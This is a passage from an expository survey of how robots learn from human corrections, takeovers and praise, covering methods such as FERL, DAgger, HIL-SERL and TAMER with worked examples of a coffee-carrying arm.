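- When only the height was wrong, the results were mixed. The one-at-a-time robot was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but worse at learning the right height.
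- In both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported having less to undo.
- The rule made no significant difference to how hard or how long people pushed.

One likely reason for the mixed result is that a clumsy push can tilt the cup more than it lowers it. The rule then updates the angle and discards the correction to the height.

Other researchers have looked for more evidence about what people mean. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025) let people speak while they push, and a language model picks out the weights to change. They report that this reduced errors in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with pushes alone. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* treats successive pushes as connected, since some make sense only together. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections,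 and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) trains one set of reward models on all three kinds of input.

### What if the robot has no feature for it?

A more serious objection is that the push may concern something the robot doesn't measure. Suppose the coffee arm has only one feature, the length of its path. The owner pushes it around the laptop, the path grows by half a metre, and the length weight rises from −1 to −0.75. The robot has learned that the owner minds long paths less. It still goes straight over the laptop next time, and enough pushes would teach it to prefer longer paths.

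Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot trust a push less when its features explain the push poorly. Their test is whether the person pushed efficiently. Suppose the robot measures only the cup's height above the table. A person who wants the cup lower should push straight down. If they twist the cup upright and happen to lower it a little, they have used much more force than the change in height required, so they were probably trying to do something else. The robot's confidence is

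confidence = k / (2λ × (strength of actual push² − strength of weakest sufficient push²))

The weakest sufficient push is the gentlest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ reflects how much people dislike effort. If the actual push has strength 5 and the weakest sufficient push has strength 4.9, their squares differ by about 1. If the weakest sufficient push has strength 1, the squares differ by 24, and the confidence is about 24 times lower.

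The robot uses recorded pushes, whose purpose the researchers knew, to turn this number into a probability that the new push concerned a feature it represents. The lower the probability, the less the robot changes its weights, so a push that almost certainly concerned something else hardly changes them.

In a study with 12 people, this method reduced the robot's regret when people corrected a feature the robot lacked (p = 0.001). Regret here means how far the robot's actual path was from the desired one in terms of the features. The robot still didn't learn what people wanted in these cases, but it avoided learning something false. When the robot had the right feature, the method made no detectable difference.

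The method can also miss the problem when an unknown feature changes along with a known one. In a related test with full demonstrations, people moved a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from a person. Some of their paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the laptop mattered. The coffee arm that measures only path length could similarly mistake a sideways push for a request for a longer path, because pushing sideways is an efficient way to lengthen a straight path.

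### Asking the person to teach the missing feature

A robot that can tell it doesn't understand a push can ask for help. In FERL, a method proposed in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for a few *feature traces* when its confidence is low. These are movements that begin where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach distance from the laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights.

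A neural network learns the feature from these traces. Each position on a trace should have more of the feature than every later one, so a trace with 39 recorded positions, roughly the average in the experiments, supplies 741 comparisons. The network fits them with the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section, applied to the strength of the feature instead of the reward. It also learns to treat all the starting points as about equal, and all the end points too. The new feature begins with a weight of zero. The robot then uses the push it couldn't explain to set the weight.

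The researchers compared FERL with learning a whole reward function from demonstrations, on a physical arm that lacked one feature in each of three tasks. FERL came closer to the true reward with every amount of data they tried, up to ten traces or demonstrations, even though they recorded more data per demonstration than per trace. Adding demonstrations did not steadily improve the results. Demonstrations mostly cover good behaviour, and the robot has to learn the features and their weights from them together. When giving a trace, a person deliberately moves the arm through bad positions, such as right above the laptop.

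Twelve other people then taught three features in a simulator, because the pandemic kept them from using the real arm. Their features were much better than random ones and not significantly worse than an expert's. Rewards built on these features beat rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm, though an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

The researchers had told these participants which feature to teach. Outside the study, someone who pushes the arm has to work out what bothered them and then think of a movement that shows it. This is easy for distance from a laptop but may be impossible for something like comfort. Words may work better for such features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses a language model to write the code for a missing feature from a typed correction.

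### What the timing of a correction reveals

All these methods compare the corrected path with the plan it replaces. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) also uses the arm's motion just before the correction. If the owner let the arm travel for four seconds and then stopped it, the motion was probably getting worse just before the stop.

The researchers turned each correction into two kinds of comparison. The first, based on *how* the person corrected the robot, ranks each moment of the new path above the matching moment of the abandoned plan. The second, based on *when* the person stepped in, ranks each moment before the correction above the next one, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse. The researchers also tried a version that assumes the behaviour improves to a peak and then gets worse. A neural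 network learned to score the robot's behaviour from these comparisons, much as a reward model does.

The data were 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They stopped the arm and supplied a new path from that point, which is closer to taking over than to nudging it. Nobody can observe how a person truly scores behaviour, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the learned scores could identify the intended goal on the table and predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in.

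In runs used to choose the models' settings, comparisons about *how* were best for finding the goal, with an error of 0.07 (0 is a perfect match) against 0.16 for comparisons about *when*. Comparisons about *when* were better for predicting the moment of correction, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds against 1.2. Using both gave good results on both tests, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data. The combination did not significantly beat the better single source on either test, but it lets one system do both jobs.

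The forecasting test is easier than real use because every trajectory in it ended in a correction. A working robot would also have to recognise when nobody is about to intervene. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot, so it is unknown whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections people make.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person who drags the arm away from a laptop also lengthens the path, changes the arm's posture and moves it relative to everything else on the desk, so the robot can't tell which change the person wanted. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) avoid this ambiguity by having the robot replay the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable.

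In the coffee example, the owner would leave the arm on Path A and slide the laptop out from under it. The time over the laptop falls from 2 seconds to 0 and the length stays at 1 metre, so the features change by (−2, 0). The usual update then gives (−1, −1), and the robot doesn't have to guess which weight the owner meant. Ngui and colleagues have so far used scene edits to learn new features, as FERL does, and leave learning the weights to future work.

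People make the edits in extended reality, where they can put a virtual arm in bad positions without breaking anything. The method's simplest model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand. Moving the laptop left therefore produces the same input as moving the hand right, and the model can learn from either change.

In the most informative test, a harmless cup sat beside the laptop. When only the robot moved in the traces, no model could identify which object to avoid, and all of them marked the area around both. When the laptop moved away from the cup in the traces, the simplest model learned roughly the right feature. Two more flexible models, which infer the relations between objects on their own, marked too wide an area. FERL failed because its input contains too little information about the scene for it to learn from such traces. The flexible models did better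 in a test where the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup, because they learned to ignore the laptop almost completely when the cup was closed.

The researchers made all the traces themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop, or how they would choose between moving it and pushing the arm. Some preferences still require a push, because people can't rearrange the desk to tell the robot that it is moving too fast.

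## What does a robot learn when someone takes over for a moment?

A push gives the coffee arm evidence about which paths its owner prefers, but the arm still has to plan the better path, which requires a list of features and a planner. Many robots have neither, because their policy is a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements. A takeover suits such a policy better, because a few seconds of steering produce a recording of the actions the robot should have taken.

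Those few seconds can be worth more than another full demonstration, because they start from a situation that the robot's own mistakes created.

### How small copying errors grow

Suppose the arm, trained on its owner's demonstrations, picks a wrong action in only 1% of the situations they covered, and each attempt lasts 100 steps. The cup stayed well clear of the laptop in every demonstration, so once a mistake brings it a few centimetres too close, the camera image looks unlike anything in the training data. The next action is then more likely to be wrong too, and it can move the arm even further from the situations demonstrated. Researchers call this compounding error.

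If the arm never recovers from its first mistake, it spends 37 of the 100 steps off course on average. If it always recovers at once, it makes one mistake on average. Doubling the attempt to 200 steps raises these averages to 114 steps off course and two mistakes.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the worst case. Let T be the number of steps and ε the chance of a wrong action in the situations that the demonstrator visited. Each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Then

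cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, T²ε is 100. The total cost of a 100-step attempt can't exceed 100, so the bound doesn't rule out a policy that fails at every step. No better general bound is possible, because in some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of T.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot first trains on ordinary demonstrations, then runs its own policy, mistakes included. For each situation it reaches, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there. The algorithm adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats. The bound becomes

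cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can correct the mistake within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. With u = 1, the middle term is 1 instead of 100, and with u = 5 it is 5. But if one mistake ruins the rest of the attempt, as when coffee spills on the keyboard, u can be as large as T, which brings the term back to 100.

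The two bounds also define ε differently. For DAgger, it measures how well a single policy can copy the expert across all the situations that the successive policies reached, some of which may make the expert hard to copy. The guarantee also assumes enough rounds of training and a convex (bowl-shaped) training loss, which neural networks don't have.

### Letting the person choose the moment

DAgger asks experts to give commands under unnatural conditions. In its simplest version, the commands don't move the robot, so giving them is like turning a disconnected steering wheel. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this makes the commands worse, because people steer by watching the effects of what they do. Another version chooses at random, with weighted odds, whether the expert or the robot acts at each step. To the expert, this can feel like a lag in the controls,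 which encourages overcorrection.

In HG-DAgger (HG stands for "human-gated"), a person watches the robot, takes over when it gets into a dangerous situation, and keeps full control until it is safe again. The algorithm adds only these recoveries to the training data. The method is unsuitable where trouble develops faster than a person can react. In other methods, the robot decides when to ask for help.

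Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same policy, trained to copy 10,000 recorded actions, and then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in the later rounds as the robot's share of control grew. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the policy trained by plain copying had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. The first two policies drove only about a kilometre each, so this is weak evidence, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge.

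The moments when a person takes over also help estimate when the policy is in danger. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the more they disagree about what to do, the higher the policy's "doubt". The algorithm records the doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these readings to get a danger threshold. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when its doubt started above the threshold as when it started below.

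### What it means when nobody steps in

HG-DAgger doesn't train on what the robot does on its own between takeovers. But an owner who lets the arm carry the cup halfway across the desk before taking over has shown that the first half of the motion was acceptable. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) used this idea to build a method called Expert Intervention Learning.

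It works with the *value* of an action, which is the total reward the robot can expect if it takes the action and then carries on. The method translates the person's behaviour into constraints on the robot's value estimates:

- Actions that the person left alone should have a value above a "good enough" threshold.
- Actions that led to a takeover should fall below it.
- During a takeover, the person's action should have a higher value than the alternatives.

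Training looks for a value function that fits these constraints, and the robot then chooses the actions with the highest values. In driving experiments, it learned from scratch to avoid collisions using a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute in total, not counting the time the expert spent watching. The robot learned to drive acceptably, not perfectly. Spencer and colleagues argue that learning the best action in every situation would require asking the expert about each one.

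What counts as good enough depends on how much trouble it is to step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, put this into a formula for the chance that a person takes over:

P(takeover) = Φ(value of the person's own action − value of what they expect the robot to do − c)

Φ is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. It rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the expression in brackets is zero. The constant c represents the effort of taking over. The formula uses the action that the person *expects* because they must decide whether to prevent the robot's action before they see it.

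Suppose steering clear of the laptop is worth 2 more than what the owner expects the arm to do, and c is 1. The owner takes over with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. If the cup is nearly empty and the difference is only 0.5, the probability falls to 0.31. If the cup is full but the controls are across the room, so that c is 3, the probability is 0.16. An owner who does nothing may therefore be satisfied with the arm's motion or just too far from the controls.

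The robot doesn't know the values or what the person expects it to do. Much like Contrastive Preference Learning, MILE uses the logarithms of a policy's probabilities in place of the values. In MILE, the policy predicts what the person would do, and a second network models what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both to make the recorded takeovers, and the stretches without any, as probable as possible.

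MILE reached 80% success on a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a tight hole, after four rounds of three supervised attempts. HG-DAgger and two other imitation methods hardly improved on the same task. Before those 12 attempts, the arm's policy had already been trained on 120 teleoperated demonstrations, but it could not complete the task. In a study with ten people, the formula also predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network or always guessing that nobody would step in.

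Korkmaz and Bıyık list two weaknesses in the formula. It depends only on the present situation, although people often wait to see whether the robot will recover. It also assumes that people anticipate the robot's actions correctly.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, address the first of these. Their network takes a sequence of seven features of an arm's motion, such as its distance to the goal and how directly it is heading there, and predicts when a person will grab the gripper to correct it. A robot can then use Bayes' rule to infer the person's goal from the timing of a correction. Suppose that people who want the cup on the left coaster step in at a given moment 30% of the time, and people who want it on the right do so 10% of the time. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, a correction at that moment makes the left coaster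 75% likely.

Timing helped the robot infer the goal early, from when the person stepped in and which way they began to move the arm. It added little when the task was to find the exact limits on where the goal could be, probably because the robot could by then also use the point where the person had let go. Timing is also an imperfect measure of how well the robot is doing. In an earlier study, the same group found that people tend to step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seems *more* competent, so a robot that treats every takeover as proof of a mistake would sometimes be wrong.

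### Adding trial and error

A policy that copies takeovers has no means of becoming better than the person at the controls. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used takeovers to guide reinforcement learning instead. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns a task in four stages:

1. A person teleoperates the arm for about five minutes to record roughly 200 examples of what success looks like and 1,000 of what it doesn't. A neural network learns to tell them apart from camera images, usually with more than 95% accuracy. This success classifier supplies the reward, which is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
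2. The person gives 20 to 30 full demonstrations, which go into a store called the demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises while the person watches and takes over when it gets stuck or heads for trouble. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer. Takeover steps go into both.
4. Throughout the practice, the learning algorithm draws half of each training batch from each buffer. It updates a value network, known as the critic, and then adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly.

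The even split lets a small number of human steps keep their influence. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the other holds 30,000, training draws each human step from the first buffer ten times as often as each robot step from the second.

The critic learns by working backwards. The value of a step is its reward plus the value of the next step, slightly reduced. If the reduction is 2% per step, an action 30 steps before success is worth 0.55, and one 60 steps before is worth 0.30. This gives the policy an incentive to finish quickly, which imitation learning doesn't provide.

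The results were striking. This table shows 7 of the 12 individual tasks, with 100 test attempts for each.

| Task | Hours of training | Imitation, success (%) | HIL-SERL, success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26 | 100 |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 95 | 100 |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41 | 100 |
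| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2 | 100 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8 | 100 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46 | 100 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | | 49.7 | 100 |

HIL-SERL needed 1 to 2.5 hours of training for each task except the timing belt. The trained robot finished a task in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation learning. People took over less and less as training went on, and eventually not at all.

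For ten of the tasks, the imitation column shows results for HG-DAgger, given the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. HG-DAgger averaged 54% on those ten, so reinforcement learning made a large difference with comparable human input. For the Jenga and pan tasks, where taking over is impractical, the column shows plain imitation of 50 and 200 demonstrations. HIL-SERL learned the Jenga task from 30 demonstrations without any takeovers, so that result doesn't show whether takeovers help.

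Removing the takeovers is a better test of their effect. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, success fell to 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard, but stayed at 100% on the pan. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot failed every time on all three tasks.

Luo, Xu and colleagues also warn against repeatedly taking over for a long stretch and finishing the task for the robot. Suppose the arm heads for the laptop, and the owner takes over and delivers the cup 30 steps later. The critic can learn that heading for the laptop is worth up to 0.55, although the arm would have earned nothing if left alone. These inflated values can make training unstable, especially early on. The researchers advise making short, specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore. This advice is hard to follow, and they themselves used long takeovers at first, while their policies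 were still poor.

### HIL-SERL on other people's robots

Several groups have run HIL-SERL on their own robots as a baseline for new methods. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks such as picking up a banana and pushing a ball. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) focused on fitting parts together and routing cables.

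| Source | HIL-SERL, success (%) | New method, same order (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues | Toaster lever 85, block in slot 73, banana 67, aubergine onto plate 55, part moved between pegs 10 | 95, 90, 95, 70, 62.5 |
| Mo and colleagues | Bell 98, ball 36, sandbag 16 | 100, 70, 68 |
| *ReF-HIL* | T-shaped block 16.7, bottle cap 1.7, gear 6.7, plug 0, two cables 0 | 100, 100, 95, 91.7, 95 |
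| Iavorskaia and colleagues | Easy peg 100, hard peg 94, vent lid 84, cable with two cameras 0, with three 0 | 100, 96, 100, 88, 100 |

HIL-SERL averaged 41% over these 18 tasks. It did worse than HG-DAgger on all five tasks in *ReF-HIL*, but better on all three of Mo and colleagues' tasks.

Part of the gap may come from shorter training. Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed 20 minutes for the easy peg and 45 for everything else, while every task in the original paper took at least an hour. But Liu and colleagues trained HIL-SERL for 143 minutes on moving a part between pegs, and it succeeded only 10% of the time. Operators also differ in when and how they take over, and every group had to adapt someone else's system to its own robot while developing a rival method. The peg results show that HIL-SERL can work elsewhere, but a new user should probably not expect its perfect scores.

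### Who gets the credit for a rescue?

Liu and colleagues blame the problem that the HIL-SERL paper warned about. A rescued attempt contains sensible steps, then the mistakes that prompted the takeover, then the person's recovery, and training credits all three for the success.

The PACT method first looks for the robot's mistakes. A small network learns from the demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, and the algorithm flags a stretch of steps before the takeover if the estimate drops. PACT then compares the critic's values for the robot's action and the person's action at the moment of takeover. If the critic gives the robot's action 0.6 and the person's 0.4, it has wrongly rated the robot's action 0.2 higher. PACT subtracts up to 0.2 from the training targets for the flagged steps, taking the full amount from the last step and about 5% of it from the first. It also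 moves the policy directly towards the person's action and away from the robot's.

Averaged over the five tasks, people controlled 32% of training steps with PACT, against 47% with HIL-SERL, and success rose from 58% to 82.5%. The researchers also compared the critics' values with the discounted rewards that the rescued attempts earned. On the flagged stretches, HIL-SERL's values were higher than those rewards on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT's were lower by 0.04 to 0.15. The lower values may be correct, because the attempts earned their rewards with a person's help. The method depends on finding the right stretch, which is harder in tasks where progress naturally goes backwards for a while or the same movement repeats.

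*ReF-HIL* also reports the opposite error, in which the critic rates good steps too low. When the reward comes only at the end of a long task, the critic is slow to learn that the early steps are good. Five minutes into training on the two-cable task, a version without the new value learning had an average error of 0.65 in its ratings of the steps in one successful attempt, mostly because it rated the early ones far too low. The full method's average error was 0.14.

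To achieve this, ReF-HIL trains a separate value function, mainly on successful human behaviour, and penalises the main critic for assigning the demonstrated behaviour a value below that function's estimate. The critic's value can still exceed the estimate if the robot finds a better way to act. ReF-HIL also lowers the values of up to ten robot steps before each takeover. Without these two measures, success on the two cables fell from 95% to 47%.

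ReF-HIL also puts a "fence" around the kinds of action that people took in similar situations. The policy can choose higher-value actions within the fence without being penalized for departing from the human example, but training pulls it back if it strays outside. The fence raised the success rate on the two cable tasks by 18 percentage points. On the gear task, the robot did better without it, succeeding 100% of the time instead of 95% and finishing in about half the time. Human guidance can hold a robot back once it needs only small adjustments it could find by itself.

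The method reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes, depending on the task. The reported margins of error come from repeated tests of the finished policies, not from repeated training, so they don't measure how much results vary by chance between training runs.

### Takeovers as preferences

A person who takes over may only want to stop the robot from doing the wrong thing, so their action may not be the right one to copy exactly. Mo and colleagues therefore treat each takeover as a comparison between the person's action and the one the robot was about to take. Training moves the policy towards the first and away from the second, and a learned "gate" between 0 and 1 sets how strongly. The gate is close to 1 where the critic rates the person's action far above the policy's current choice, and it falls as that gap narrows. Where nobody has taken over, training moves the gate towards 0.

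They tested this with deliberately crude takeovers, in which the person only moved the arm away from danger, not back onto a good path. On the sandbag task, success fell from 68% to 52%, compared with a fall from 66% to 30% for a competing method that partly imitates takeovers. But with preferences alone and no task reward, the robot rang the bell in only 34% of attempts.

The bell also shows why success rates can mislead. A robot that learns only to make contact tends to approach from the side, where it may tip the bell over, but its trainers wanted it to press from above. Similarly, in *Res-HIL*, a robot trained with HIL-SERL was supposed to insert a vent lid one edge first, but in some attempts it pushed the lid straight through the opening, which could damage real parts. Counting those attempts as successes would raise HIL-SERL's score from 84% to 100%. HIL-SERL was also the fastest method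 on that task, at 2 seconds against 6 for Res-HIL. A reward for finishing, with extra value for finishing soon, doesn't depend on how the robot does the task.

### Keeping what the robot already knows

HIL-SERL learns the whole task during practice. Res-HIL keeps an imitation policy, trained on 20 demonstrations, and never changes it. A second network learns a correction, and the robot carries out the sum of the two. The correction starts at zero, so the robot begins practice with whatever skill the demonstrations gave it. (RECAP, which uses takeovers to improve large robot models, also starts from a trained policy.)

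When a person takes over, the second network learns what the correction should have been from the difference between the person's action and the frozen policy's action. The takeover also reduces the reward for the robot's previous three steps, by 0.05 for the most recent, 0.03 for the one before and 0.018 for the one before that. These penalties are small compared with the reward of 10 for success.

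On the easy peg task, the full method reached 100% in 8 minutes. Without directly copying human corrections, it reached 20% in 30 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% in the same time, but people had to take over throughout. So on this task the content of the takeovers mattered more than their timing, though both helped.

Iavorskaia and colleagues also tried collecting more demonstrations instead. For the cable task, 100 demonstrations took about an hour, and plain imitation then succeeded in 92% of attempts with three cameras and 80% with two. Res-HIL's 20 demonstrations would have taken about 12 minutes at that pace. After 10 more minutes of supervised practice, it also reached 92% with three cameras, but only 66% with two. The full 45 minutes of practice raised success to 100% and 88%, for nearly the same total time as the 100 demonstrations. With Res-HIL, though, the person spent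 much of that time watching the arm instead of steering it.

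## Can praise and blame train a robot?

A person watching a robot arm practise can use one word or button press to tell it whether it is doing well. Reinforcement learning can use this evaluative feedback as a reward by counting "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1 and training the robot to maximise the total. This method can fail badly, even when the person praises only the right actions.

### When praise pays better than finishing

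Suppose the cup is three steps from its coaster. The owner says "good" (+1) whenever the arm moves a step closer and says nothing (0) when it moves a step back. The attempt ends when the cup reaches the coaster. The robot uses a discount factor of 0.9, so praise counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later, 0.81 if two steps later, and so on.

- Going straight to the coaster earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.
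- Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + … = 5.26.

A robot that maximises this total never delivers the coffee, because delivery ends the praise. The owner could prevent this by giving −1 for every step back, which cuts the loop's total to 0.53.

Programmers who write rewards by hand have run into the same problem. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles because riding away cost nothing. Adding such hints to a task's reward is called reward shaping. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the hints cannot change which policy is best if they have this form:

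bonus = γ × Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is any score the designer gives to situations, as long as the end of an attempt scores 0. Let Φ be minus the number of steps left. The first step forward then earns 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2, and stepping back again earns 0.9 × (−3) − (−2) = −0.7. Going straight to the coaster earns 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 3.0 in bonuses, and the endless loop also earns 3.0.

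The totals match because each bonus adds a potential that the next one subtracts. Only the starting potential remains, and the robot can't change that. So only the task's own reward separates the two behaviours. If delivery is worth 10, going straight there adds 8.1 and looping adds nothing.

This protects a reward function that already exists. An owner who trains by praise alone has no such function, and would have to scold the robot by the right amount for every backward step.

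### How people actually use reward and punishment

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether people avoid such loops. Participants trained cartoon dogs to follow a path into a house without stepping in the garden. They saw each possible move on a nine-tile grid, one at a time, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. They also said which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to no feedback, so the researchers could look for loops that, by the participants' own standards, would attract a dog.

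Of the 39 participants, 36 created at least one. Fifteen people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 tended to reward the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even if it was walking away from the house.

In a later experiment, the dog improved over several simulated days. After it had done the task perfectly for seven days, people praised correct steps along the way less, but their feedback was still clearly positive. The one loop the researchers tested no longer reliably gave the dog a net reward. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate, giving a treat to tell the dog that its move was right and expecting it to understand.

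People can also be generous with praise when it isn't deserved. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 18 people trained an agent on a simulated cooking task. In the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst, 16 of them gave more positive than negative rewards. Knox and Stone found the same imbalance over whole sessions in 45 of 46 people who had trained agents on two other tasks. Generosity makes loops more likely, but Ho's participants created them even though they used reward and punishment about equally.

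### TAMER: predict the praise, ignore the future

If praise means "that was right", a robot can learn to predict it instead of accumulating it. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a method called TAMER on this idea. It repeats three steps:

1. Predict what feedback the person would give for each action available now.
2. Take the action with the highest prediction.
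3. When feedback arrives, adjust the predictions to fit it. If none arrives, change nothing, because the person may have stopped paying attention.

In the coffee example, TAMER learns to predict 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so it steps forward at every position until the cup arrives. It has no incentive to loop because it never adds up future praise, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. Instead, it relies on the person to consider each action's consequences before judging it.

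People also take time to react, so a "good" may refer to something the robot did half a second ago. TAMER spreads the credit over recent actions according to how likely the person was to mean each one. Suppose the robot acts every 0.15 seconds and any reaction time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds is equally likely. If the feedback arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit. The one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

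In Knox and Stone's tests of TAMER on two simulated tasks, human feedback gave agents a quick start but not the best final performance. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and the agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. A competing method that learned without a person cleared 5 per game by then and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In the second task, a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. Agents trained by 19 people outperformed a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five attempts, after which a well-tuned version of the algorithm caught up.

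*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the original TAMER's simple linear model with a neural network that works from images. Before anyone gave feedback, part of the network learned to compress game screens into 100 numbers. During training, the system reused old feedback many times. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play Atari Bowling, giving roughly 1,000 signals, and six of the agents ended up playing better than their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. A video game with four possible actions is much simpler than controlling a robot arm, though.

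### What ignoring the future costs

In a 2014 paper, Knox and Stone tested how far ahead a learner can look for human praise before its performance suffers. They used models of the feedback from the 19 trainers in the hill-climbing task as reward functions, with different discount factors. All 19 models produced the worst possible performance with a discount factor of 1, which counts all future praise in full, and 18 did with a factor of 0.99.

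Those trainers had been working with an agent that ignored the future, so they had no chance to adapt to one that looked ahead. In a second experiment, people trained a simulated robot to cross a small maze, using one of five discount factors to set how much the robot valued future reward. Performance again got worse as the robot looked further ahead, and about 87% of trainers created loops with positive total reward. One person whose robot used a discount factor of 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

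But a robot that ignores the future learns only which actions its owner likes, not what those actions are meant to achieve. If someone puts a vase on the arm's usual route, praise for following that route doesn't help the arm find another way to the coaster, so the owner has to teach the new route as well. Knox and Stone say this forces the trainer to micromanage.

Making the task continuous partly solved this problem. When the robot reaches the goal, it returns to the start and can keep earning praise. In the coffee example, repeated deliveries earn +1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, more than the loop's 5.26. With this change, people successfully trained a maze robot that used a discount factor of 0.99. Further tests suggested that the robot had learned more about where the goal was and could cope better with changes to the maze.

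This worked with an algorithm that had a model of the maze and kept recalculating the value of every square. Generous praise caused trouble again when Knox and Stone used algorithms that, like many practical methods, mostly updated the values of squares near the robot.

### COACH: praise as a comment on improvement

TAMER can handle some change in a person's standards, but it treats feedback on an action as independent of how well the robot usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that the two are related. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog whose behaviour was secretly scripted. The dog did the task badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds, then acceptably in the third. Everyone therefore rated the same first step in round three, on a scale from −50 to 50.

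| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback on the same step |
| --- | --- |
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the policy would normally achieve. Suppose going over the laptop is worth 1, skirting its edge is worth 2 and making a wide detour is worth 3. While the arm usually goes over the laptop, skirting the edge has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise, but once the arm usually makes the detour, skirting the edge has an advantage of about −1 and deserves blame. The detour's advantage is then close to 0, so the owner can stop praising it.

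Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic to estimate advantage. COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, uses the person's feedback instead:

θ ← θ + α × f × (gradient of π) / π

Here θ is the policy's parameters, f is the feedback, α sets the size of the change, and π is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient is the direction of change in θ that raises π fastest. Dividing by π compensates for common actions receiving feedback more often. For example, if a policy has one adjustable preference for each of two equally likely actions and α = 1, a single +1 raises the probability of the action taken from 50% to 73%, a single −1 lowers it to 27%, and silence leaves it unchanged.

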